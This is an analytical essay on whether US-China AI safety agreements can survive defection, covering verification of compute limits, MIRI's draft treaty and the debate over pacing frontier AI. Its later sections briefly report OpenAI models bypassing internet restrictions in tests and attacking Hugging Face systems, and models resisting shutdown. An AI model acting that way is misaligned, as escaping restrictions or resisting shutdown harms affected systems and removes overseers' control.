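# Do international AI safety agreements help if major states defect, and can they hand rivals a military lead?

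## What an AI safety agreement is and what defection means

An AI safety agreement is an understanding between states that limits the development or use of advanced AI, or requires them to tell each other about its dangers. It may be a treaty with inspectors or a single sentence in a summit statement. Interest in such agreements comes mostly from concern about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some researchers and governments think these models could help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction, carry out large cyberattacks or escape human control, and all of these harms would spread beyond the developer's home country. Most frontier development happens in the United States and China, so most proposals start with those two governments.

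A state defects when it refuses to join an agreement, breaks it secretly or openly, or withdraws once leaving becomes useful. Critics of AI agreements expect major states to do at least one of these. They also worry that, because advanced AI has military uses, a state that limited its AI development while a rival continued might end up with weaker armed forces.

### Two questions and their baseline

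The dispute combines the question of whether an agreement lowers danger with the question of whether it can weaken the states that comply, each compared with having no agreement. The answers can differ, because an agreement could make a catastrophe less likely and still reduce one party's lead.

Unilateral restraint means holding back when a rival has not promised to do the same or does not keep its promise. It can leave a state no safer and also behind its rival. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of a carelessly developed model that would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction. If only one state takes care, it still faces terrorists who use the other state's model, and it has weakened its own AI industry. This probably does not hold for all risks, since a state that prevents an accident in its own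 laboratories removes one source of accidents, whatever its rival does.

Both questions require comparing an agreement with continued competition, not with a safe world. If China signed a limit and then secretly trained a forbidden model, that would be a serious breach. But it would not by itself show that the agreement had made things worse, because without the agreement China and everyone else could have trained the same model openly. Likewise, US power under an agreement should be compared with the lead the United States would have after more years of racing, which may be larger than today's lead or may be nothing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

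Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence (AI far better than people at all mental tasks). They acknowledge that their proposed agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the US technological lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and hurt industry. They accept these harms because they think racing to build superintelligence is worse, and they cite many experts who put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Much of the disagreement over defection is about how dangerous that race is. A reader who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% could accept all their other claims, including their view of how often states would cheat, and still reject the agreement.

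Chinese officials also fear losing ground. In the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, said they naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

### How companies train frontier models, and why armies want them

A frontier model is a set of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights, which start out close to random. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Further training on narrower material, such as worked problems, comes afterwards. Engineers don't write the resulting skills in by hand, and they can't yet reliably tell what skills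 a model has by inspecting its weights.

All that nudging is arithmetic, and the processing power that performs it is called compute. Training runs are usually measured by their number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a simple step such as a multiplication. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to figures used by Scher and colleagues. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most 989 trillion operations a second, so one chip running at full speed would need almost 130 years. A developer who wants the model this year has to split the work among many chips connected by very fast links. Baker and colleagues say that frontier development takes thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and that the largest projects were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. This is why many proposals for limiting AI focus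 on chips, which inspectors can count. New algorithms are harder to track because people can carry them in their heads.

Frontier models are also dual-use, meaning they serve both civilian and military ends, because their training produces general skills that can be applied to either. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software so that engineers can repair them has also found the flaws that an attacker needs. The Los Angeles Times reports that people across industry and government regard Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, as an unprecedented cyberweapon. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes command software from defence contractors that assigns tasks to drones and proposes steps for finding and striking a target. Contractors have also partnered with AI companies to build military tools on frontier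 models. The military product may differ from the civilian one only in some extra training data, the equipment its users connect to it, and their orders.

A limit on frontier training therefore also limits some future military tools, whether or not the negotiators intend it. But as Baker and colleagues point out, small models are often good enough for narrow military tasks, so a state could obey a strict limit on frontier AI and keep improving its drones.

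### Three kinds of agreement

The most demanding agreements limit the development of frontier AI itself. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept at a monitored site. The limit was chosen because 16 such chips at full speed would take two years to complete a forbidden run. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, so the draft also restricts some AI research. Scher and colleagues call their thresholds guesses and say that the political will for the treaty does not exist. Baker and colleagues mention a milder rule, which would require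 developers to test each frontier model for its usefulness in making weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely.

Rules on military use can restrict what armed forces do with AI without restricting the technology itself. In November 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times, the United States and China agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The agreement didn't require either side to train smaller models or give up chips. But two governments could disagree in good faith about whether software that sorts warnings counts as part of nuclear command. Fujimoto and Benz describe a US military plan, which predates the accord, for a network in which AI sorts incoming information for commanders. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command and communications into that network.

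Exchanges of information impose no limits on AI. Fujimoto and Benz class this kind of transparency as a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces risk through openness and cooperation. The current example is a channel through which Washington and Beijing would warn each other of serious AI incidents. Both governments announced it in September 2026, in a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as being established, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent breaking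 into computers in either country on its own. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning.

### Four ways to defect

When a state stays out of an agreement, the others know from the start that it has promised nothing. They can refuse to sign without it, set looser limits, or deny it chips. The compliant states lose ground gradually, as the outsider catches up or pulls ahead at the ordinary pace of its research. Scher and colleagues think that a halt by the United States and China alone, without enforcement against everyone else, would probably hold for a couple of years before the next-closest developer reached the frontier.

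Cheating secretly is worse than leaving openly, because the compliant state keeps holding back in the false belief that its rival is doing the same. This gives a state a reason to stay in the agreement and cheat, since leaving openly would free its rival to advance too. The compliant state may not find out until the cheater uses the new capability. Suspicion does damage even when nobody is cheating. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, and they concede that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

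In an open breach, the compliant state knows about the violation and can resume work at once. The defector still gains a head start, because it is already training during the months the compliant state spends reassembling teams and chips. Better monitoring does little about this. Scher and colleagues say their methods for catching covert violations do not prevent overt ones, for which they rely on export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt the project. Some cases fall between secret and open defection, such as when a state turns inspectors away without admitting anything. Baker and colleagues suggest that other states could presume a violation from the refusal, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

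A state that withdraws lawfully breaks no promise. Arms treaties commonly let a party leave after giving notice, as the United States did when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Notice gives the other parties some time to prepare, but they have weaker grounds for punishing a state that has followed the rules. The departing state also keeps whatever the agreement allowed it to have, such as data centres and trained staff, and it can choose when to leave.

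The harm from a defection depends heavily on what the agreement covered. If one government fails to report an incident, the other is roughly where it would have been without a reporting channel, or slightly worse off if it took the silence as reassurance. A breach of the rule on nuclear command could make a crisis far more dangerous, and it might be nearly invisible because it could be a software change inside a secret system. But it would not set back the other side's AI research, because the rule never slowed that research. Under limits on development, the compliant state stops work that its rival may be continuing. The fear of handing over a military lead is mostly about agreements of that kind.

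### Checking and responding

Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement, rather than relying on its word. For AI, an inspector might confirm that a data centre ran only the work its owner declared.

Checking compliance helps only if it leads to timely detection, which means discovering a breach while there is still time to respond before the cheater gains a lasting advantage. A frontier training run takes months, so inspectors who discover one in its first weeks may be able to get it stopped. Once training is finished, the model is a file, and its owner can copy it and hide the copies.

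How much warning other states get depends on how quickly a defector can break out, meaning move from apparent compliance to a forbidden capability. A state that keeps the necessary equipment and staff ready can do this quickly. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets states keep their AI chips for running existing models. They say a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, but they chose the shorter warning to preserve the civilian benefits.

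Verification establishes whether a state has broken the agreement, and enforcement is what other states do in response. In the nuclear field, different bodies do these two jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects, and it refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council, for enforcement. A violation can therefore go unpunished even when inspections work perfectly.

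People who agree on these definitions still disagree about what to do. Sceptics hold that major states will stay out, cheat or leave, so agreements restrain only the states that keep them and give the others a military lead. Supporters of verified limits answer that even bitter rivals can keep an agreement when each can check on the other and each fears an unrestrained race. Others would give up on broad limits and rely on narrow agreements, export rules that keep advanced chips from rivals, and deterrence, including the threat to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. Fujimoto and Benz compare this form of deterrence to mutual assured destruction.

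## The case that agreements bind only the states that keep them

Sceptics of AI agreements usually make several claims at once. Set out step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. AI is becoming central to national power, so a limit on AI is a limit on a state's strength.
2. States under the rule of law enforce their treaties at home, while authoritarian states ignore theirs when a treaty gets in the way.
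3. Inspectors cannot check AI as they check missiles, so a state that cheats will probably get away with it.
4. A state that is behind gains when the leader slows down.
5. An agreement would therefore hold back the United States and its allies while China and other rivals caught up or moved ahead.

### The argument in its holders' terms

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published on the law and security site Lawfare, McBride and Thierer (2025) treat the US lead in AI as part of national security. They say AI already gives the US military advantages in cyber defence and autonomous systems. In their view, safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", so if Washington accepted new limits, other countries would use the time to catch up or even race ahead. They also argue that, even without cheating, Washington and Beijing would struggle to define a safe AI model, since people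 within a single country already disagree and two rival governments would find it even harder to agree. They call talks wise but object to formally binding constraints.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further and claim that China wants AI arms control. Their article comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank. They argue that China's leaders intend to cheat, knowing that the rule of law would make Americans comply, and that China gains if everyone else slows down because it is behind in frontier models and the hardware to run them. They cite trade agreements, which they say gave China access to foreign markets while it used state power to prevent enforcement against itself. They see "essentially zero" likelihood that any treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies. They argue that the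 United States should instead deny China advanced chips and move as fast as it can.

Dodge and Hochberg observe that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon without changing anything in an inspector's inventory. They disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the part of their article that contains this point. That is a good reason to check its facts elsewhere, but it doesn't settle whether the argument is sound. McBride and Thierer made a similar argument a year and a half earlier. They argued that nuclear weapons can be monitored because they often need components that are scarce, expensive or hard to move. Checking an AI agreement would take deep access to models, data and company code, which they think states and companies are very unlikely to grant.

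The argument is much older than frontier AI. In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray concluded that arms control has never worked because it never can. He argued that the more strongly states are moved to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. Friendly states could easily agree on limits but don't need them, so arms control fails between the adversaries who do. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) applies this argument to China and Russia. Trachtenberg says both want to displace the United States as the leading power and are building up their militaries to do so. They would therefore see an American offer of "stability" as an offer to remain second-class.

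Defenders of arms control also assume that states are hostile to each other. In *No Losers*, Perkovich quotes a classic definition of arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, meant to make war less likely, less violent and less expensive to prepare for. Two states that want to defeat each other can still both want to avoid an accidental war. Gray's thesis holds only if hostile states share too few interests of this kind to support an agreement. With AI, whether they share enough probably depends on the danger in question.

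### The Trump administration's reason

President Trump's stated reason for resisting limits is the US lead. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Later that month he said, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

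At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has "robust" in place of "globalist". The difference matters a little, because "robust regulation" would include domestic rules as well as international ones.

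None of these remarks mentions Chinese cheating. Trump's objection would apply equally to an agreement that both sides kept. But he does not reject every agreement. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he accepted the channel for reporting AI incidents but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. In practice, his position is close to the distinction McBride and Thierer draw between dialogue and binding limits.

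### How a state that is behind gains

Suppose the best US company is six months ahead of the best Chinese one, the gap Scher and colleagues estimated, and both advance at the same speed. If a treaty froze AI at today's US level, the US company would have to stop, while the Chinese company could lawfully keep working and catch up in six months. A higher ceiling would only delay this. If it were set a year above today's US level, the US company would reach it in twelve months and the Chinese company in eighteen.

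Nobody cheats in this example, but China would have to break the ceiling to move ahead of the United States. McBride and Thierer warn that rivals would catch up or race ahead. A well-verified treaty could prevent the racing ahead but not the catching up. If Trump is right that the United States is "leading by a lot", it has more to lose, but it can also slow down for longer before China draws level.

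Which side a treaty favors depends on what it limits. If it capped each side's stock of AI chips at current holdings, the state with more chips would keep its advantage, and Chinese suspicion that American proposals are traps would be reasonable. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reports that Amodei wants verifiable agreements with China, along with tighter chip export controls and better protection against technology theft, so that US companies could slow down and still stay ahead. This plan addresses the worry that China would catch up, but it also gives China less reason to sign.

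Whether China wants limits on AI is also less clear than Dodge and Hochberg suggest, and a state can benefit from limits on the leader while refusing limits on itself. Before meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi then spoke of keeping AI under human control, which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as some openness to setting boundaries. McBride and Thierer expect China to stay out, citing its refusal to sign even a nonbinding blueprint on military AI.

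### Useless or harmful

The argument can support the weak claim that agreements achieve nothing, or the strong claim that they leave the states that keep them worse off. Politicians and analysts often make both. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), a study of arms control in this century, the George W. Bush administration considered formal arms control unnecessary, and dangerous if it hindered military capabilities the United States needed.

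The weak claim, that these agreements restrain no one, rests on fewer premises. If AI matters enough to national power that states want to cheat, and nobody can catch or punish them, then all of them will cheat, regardless of which states are democracies or which one is behind. Gray's thesis also supports only the weak claim. States that are too hostile to accept real limits will sign either nothing or a trivial treaty, and no state loses a lead by signing a trivial treaty.

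The strong claim holds only if the treaty affects the parties differently. This might happen through cheating, if the United States complied, China didn't, and Washington failed to respond until the gap was serious. That requires both unequal compliance and weak inspection. The treaty might also let the side that is behind catch up, which requires only that AI is important and that one side is ahead. Better inspection would reduce the harm from cheating but would do nothing to stop the other side from catching up, so supporters of treaties can't answer the whole claim by promising more inspectors.

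In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study of a century of US practice, Dodge (2026) argues that treaties can also do harm through domestic politics. Leaders who have celebrated a treaty don't want to tell voters that it has failed, so they play down violations and delay rearming. She also says that a state that obeys a treaty learns less than a violator does about the weapons it covers. Dodge and Hochberg extend this argument to AI in their joint article. If they are right, a country that stopped frontier research would also be worse at judging what a cheater might build and how to defend against it.

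One of Dodge's examples is nuclear testing. The United States stopped testing warheads in the 1990s and has kept to the terms of the test ban treaty that President Clinton signed. Dodge says the country has since lost much of its skill in developing and producing warheads, while Russia and China did not bind themselves in the same way. But the Senate rejected the treaty, so it never became binding US law, and successive presidents chose to continue the policy. Any harm from this restraint came more from political habit than from the rule of law, and a later president could have reversed the policy.

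Dodge's conclusion is also more conditional than her title suggests. She thinks the United States is likely to be safer without arms control treaties as Washington has typically handled them. But she would still let it negotiate with the help of a "red team", a group that attacks the negotiators' assumptions.

### Whether "hard to verify" means "will be broken"

Whether a state breaks an agreement depends on what it would gain, how likely others are to find out, and what they would do about it. If inspectors have a one-in-five chance of finding a violation, a state can still expect to lose by cheating when the penalty is more than five times the gain. But even near-certain discovery won't deter cheating if no penalty follows.

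Dodge's history is mainly about missing penalties. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles even though the victors at first had almost unlimited access to inspect the country. Dodge concludes that the causes were political hostility and a lack of will to enforce the treaty, which better inspection would not have fixed. This makes the difficulty of inspecting AI less important than Dodge and Hochberg imply. A sceptic could reply that an AI treaty would face the same lack of will, with worse evidence, and that ambiguous evidence gives a reluctant government an excuse to do nothing. That seems right, but Washington can partly remedy the lack of will. Dodge wants Congress to require each administration to spell out in advance the consequences of violations.

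Dodge and Hochberg also seem to underestimate how much can be inspected. They say computing time, model weights, talent and electricity are not amenable to inspections or ceilings. Yet their own policy would control advanced chips, remote access to them, and chips already sold, so someone would have to track the chips under that policy as well as under an agreement. Their best answer is probably that an exporter doesn't need China's consent to refuse a sale, whereas an inspector needs it to enter a Chinese data centre.

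McBride and Thierer concede that training the best models takes vast resources, but they expect this to change quickly. The resources needed to reach any fixed level of ability do fall quickly, but the largest projects were still growing when they wrote. Falling costs are therefore a bigger problem for a permanent ban on a fixed level of ability than for a rule covering only the largest projects of the day.

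### Whether only authoritarian states cheat

Dodge argues that the division of powers and relative openness of the US system make deliberate violations nearly impossible, whereas in an autocracy the public may not know about a violation, may approve of it, or may have no influence over it. This is plausible for AI, because a forbidden training run at a US company would involve many employees, any of whom could talk to a reporter or a member of Congress.

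However, she relies on case histories, not a count of treaties kept and broken by each type of government, and one of the cases is evidence against her claim. She dates Germany's first naval violations to the early 1920s, when Germany was a parliamentary democracy, and says almost all its politicians supported the interwar violations and helped cover them up. McBride and Thierer also write that nations cheat when their security or prosperity is at risk, and they do not limit this to autocracies.

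Sceptics could base their argument on a state's aims instead of its type of government. On this view, a state that wants to overturn the existing order will break the rules that preserve it, whether or not it holds elections. This is closer to Trachtenberg's position and fits the Germany of the 1920s better. But sceptics would then need evidence that China's leaders value a particular AI capability more than they fear the danger the agreement is meant to prevent. That may well be true of faster targeting software, but it is much less obvious for a model that its own developers might fail to control.

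The rule of law also matters only when an agreement becomes law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement released after the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An American court would have nothing to enforce, so the United States is about as legally free to break this agreement as China is.

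### The race as the alternative

The strong claim also depends on how dangerous continued racing would be, and sceptics disagree about that. McBride and Thierer mostly think the dangers are small. They call fears about AI's effect on democracy overblown and say AI is unlikely to lead to new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes Trump calling the industry's warnings "a hoax", and reports that his former AI adviser David Sacks suspects Anthropic of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals.

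If the dangers are small, racing does little harm and the argument works well. But McBride and Thierer wrote in January 2025, before OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had bypassed internet restrictions during cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform. The incident makes it harder to dismiss the danger of AI systems acting outside their developers' control, though it doesn't show that AI will help anyone make a biological weapon.

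Dodge and Hochberg accept that the danger is real. They cite tests in which models resisted shutdown, and they call it incredibly important to find some way of controlling the spread of the most advanced AI. They recommend speed anyway because they think no treaty would slow China, and they would rather the United States won the race than lost it. This follows if a treaty would not reduce the danger at all, but if it would reduce it somewhat, they would have to weigh that benefit against the lost lead, and they don't. They also don't estimate how many accidents the United States might cause by going as quickly as possible.

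Trump's answer is that winning would itself help deal with the risks. For that to work, the United States would at some point have to give up part of its lead to work on safety. A government that believes every slowdown helps China would find it hard to decide when to do that.

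## The case that rivals can keep verified limits

Supporters of verified limits can grant the sceptics that Washington and Beijing distrust each other, because their argument rests on shared danger and inspection.

### What a cheater gains when both sides share the danger

With most weapons, a state that cheats on a limit gains at its rival's expense. Extra missiles hidden by a country, for example, make it stronger and are unlikely to harm it. But a superintelligence that its makers couldn't control would endanger the cheater's own leaders as much as anyone else. Scher and colleagues base their draft treaty on the premise that whoever develops such a system, anywhere, threatens everyone.

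Suppose a government thinks that secretly building superintelligence would bring it world dominance with 90% probability and human extinction with 10%, and that keeping the agreement would bring neither. Cheating then makes sense only if the government considers extinction less than nine times as bad as dominance is good. Most leaders would presumably refuse that bet. If the government instead puts the chances at 99.9% and 0.1%, the threshold rises to 999 times, and an ambitious leader might accept. The risk of extinction can deter cheating without an inspector or court, which partly answers the complaint that nobody punishes cheats. But it deters a government only as far as the government believes in it, and Scher and colleagues say that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

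The calculation also changes if the government thinks its rival is already cheating. Extinction may then come anyway, and holding back mostly lets the rival win the race. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Governments can reason the same way, so fear of superintelligence can drive a race as easily as it can stop one. Which of these happens depends on whether each government can confirm that the other has stopped. Supporters therefore emphasize verification, and their case fails if inspectors can't provide it.

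Terrorists' access to weapons of mass destruction is also a shared danger, but it deters cheating less than the fear of losing control of a model does. A group that designed a pathogen with a Chinese model's help could attack China as easily as the United States, so neither government gains much from releasing such a model untested. But the danger comes from letting other people use the model. A state could train it in secret, keep it from the public and use it in its own weapons laboratories, with little extra risk unless someone stole it. Only the fear of losing control gives a state a selfish reason not to train the model at all. Fear of terrorism therefore supports rules about release, such as the testing requirement that Baker and colleagues mention, better than it supports limits on training.

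### The draft treaty of November 2025

Scher and colleagues' draft applies this reasoning to training. The last column below shows how long each size of run would take at full speed on 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that could stay unmonitored.

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to about a week |
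| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |

A small group with 16 hidden chips could finish a run of 10²³ FLOP, which needs approval, in about ten weeks. Crossing the threshold for prohibited runs in a reasonable time would take many more chips, which would be harder to hide.

The chip limit would not last without the draft's restrictions on research. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and about two after two years. By the third year, even one chip would be too many. Breakthroughs could force governments to lower the limit faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

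The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, but exempts work on specific applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Governments would watch them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs the treaty allows, since a new method would be evidence of banned research.

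The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate inspections. Each country would gather its AI chips in facilities it controls, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. The two governments could also use their own intelligence services to check on each other. In a follow-up post, the drafting team at MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) adds that credible suspicions could trigger an inspection within 24 hours. The technical body could also change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous, and the change would stand for 30 days unless the Council objected.

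States would answer a breach with diplomacy and economic sanctions first. If those failed, states could launch cyberattacks on the project, then seize or disable its hardware, and in extreme cases destroy it. States that had never joined the agreement would face the same measures.

The agreement has no fixed term, and Scher and colleagues say the halt could last decades. One possible condition for lifting it is a record, over several years, of solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. A withdrawing state would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, and other states could still act against it afterwards if it raced for superintelligence. A state therefore could not lawfully withdraw with its data centres intact.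 But a state that left to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to give up the chips it needed, so it would soon be openly breaching the agreement.

### States outside the coalition

A treaty that only some states join could make matters worse, because the most careful developers would slow down while the most reckless kept going. MIRI takes this objection seriously and adds to it. States outside the agreement are expensive to monitor, can hire away researchers, and can host secret projects for members. Companies in member states would face competitors with lower safety costs and would lobby their governments to stay out. If one state rushed to build superintelligence and the others doubted they could stop it, they might abandon the agreement and race too.

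MIRI's main answer is that very few companies can make advanced AI chips. American firms, mostly Nvidia, design the large majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them in a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the smallest circuits, and two Korean firms and one American firm supply most of the high-speed memory the chips need. A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies could refuse to sell any of this to outsiders and stop them from renting chips remotely. The chips outsiders already owned would wear out or become obsolete.

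States that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and poorer ones would get help paying for monitoring. States that stayed out would face trade restrictions and bans on selling their AI services to members. Members would also bar their citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest.

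This is a good answer for a state with few chips and no way to make more. It even works fairly well against Russia, which has nuclear weapons but none of the companies in MIRI's account of the supply chain. Refusing to sell chips to Russia doesn't require military action on Russian territory. MIRI concedes that researchers outside the coalition could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips with better algorithms, though it thinks this would take a state with little compute many years.

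MIRI compares its approach with the treatment of North Korea and Iran. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, which it still has despite severe sanctions, while other states have repeatedly sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. MIRI says a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cancel out the sacrifices of every member, so by that standard one failure like North Korea's could defeat the whole agreement.

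### A nuclear power that makes its own chips

China has nuclear weapons and is trying to build its own version of each step in the chip supply chain. MIRI assumes in its answer that China joins early, and the answer is much weaker if China stays out or later breaks the agreement.

Refusing to sell chips and equipment would still slow China down. MIRI says China's progress on chipmaking is slow because modern hardware is so complex. But China already has frontier developers and a stock of chips, and a delay helps only if the other states know what they will do when it ends. Sanctions on an economy of China's size would also hurt the countries that imposed them, and China could retaliate against a cyberattack. Seizing or destroying data centres on Chinese territory would mean war with a nuclear power.

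MIRI argues that releasing an uncontrolled superintelligence would be worse than nuclear war. A government that was sure a Chinese project would release one might risk a strike, but a government that put the chance at 10% might reasonably refuse. Beijing could guess this, which would make the threat of a strike a weaker deterrent.

The United States would be even harder to stop if it defected, because American companies and US allies control most of the chokepoints and China would have few chip supplies to withhold. The Executive Council would not help much in either case, since its only initial members would be the United States and China, the two most powerful potential defectors.

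A great power would therefore comply mainly because it feared the technology itself and expected its rival to resume training after discovering a breach. The draft strengthens this deterrent by letting states keep their chips, since the rival could restart training as quickly as a cheater could. Both states would then be back in the race they had tried to avoid, with the cheater perhaps somewhat ahead.

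### The two appeals to "pace" AI

Some people inside AI companies want a slowdown that falls well short of MIRI's halt. In July 2026, employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called for the ability to pace frontier AI, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its signatories included Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders and people at OpenAI. Anthropic endorsed it, citing its own research on AI systems that help build their successors. A company can support having the means to slow down without promising to use them, which may be partly why people at competing companies were willing to sign.

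The letter drew attention to whether a slowdown needs China's agreement. *America First*, a response to it, points out that the case for coordination assumes China would otherwise overtake the United States. It claims that only the United States can currently produce a frontier model, and asks whether the country could therefore slow down alone. The answer depends partly on how Chinese companies keep up. If they rely heavily on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), an American slowdown would slow them too. They might catch up with the United States but then find it much harder to move ahead. If they rely mainly on their own research, they could keep going.

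Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a more detailed plan in September. He now believes that AI's growing role in AI research, together with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, makes a slower pace necessary, though he does not want to stop training. His plan has three parts:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
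- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic's evaluators can report on what the company is doing, but their presence doesn't require it to slow down. Anthropic's unilateral commitment therefore gave China and other companies little advantage.

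Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons. He expects Chinese projects to run risks of misalignment "that US companies are carefully preventing". He thinks that even if those projects avoided disaster, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

This reasoning weakens the argument from shared danger, because two governments can fear the same catastrophe while each believes the other's carelessness would cause it. Each then has a reason to develop advanced AI first. After the Hugging Face attack, Chinese officials would have some grounds to doubt that American companies are the careful ones.

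The length of the lead is a problem too. Amodei says an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment research. If the US lead is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, democracies would need to widen it or get China to slow down as well. Amodei wants to try both, through tighter chip controls and negotiation. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he describes four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One of them is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which he compares to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. One objection in the column is that satellites can count missiles, but nobody can measure the rate of self-improvement from outside.

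The first Chinese reaction was hostile, with the state-backed newspaper Global Times calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to the same paper, suggests that negotiators should emphasise what both countries stand to lose. That might be easier than it sounds, because the Global Times editorial itself warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. MIRI's argument depends on that same danger, though one editorial doesn't commit Beijing to anything.

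In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that a pause would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed a US law that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Anthropic would try a 14-day version voluntarily.

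In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this would gain too little time. Using its model, the group made median estimates, with wide uncertainty, that the longer waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day version by about two weeks even if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary.

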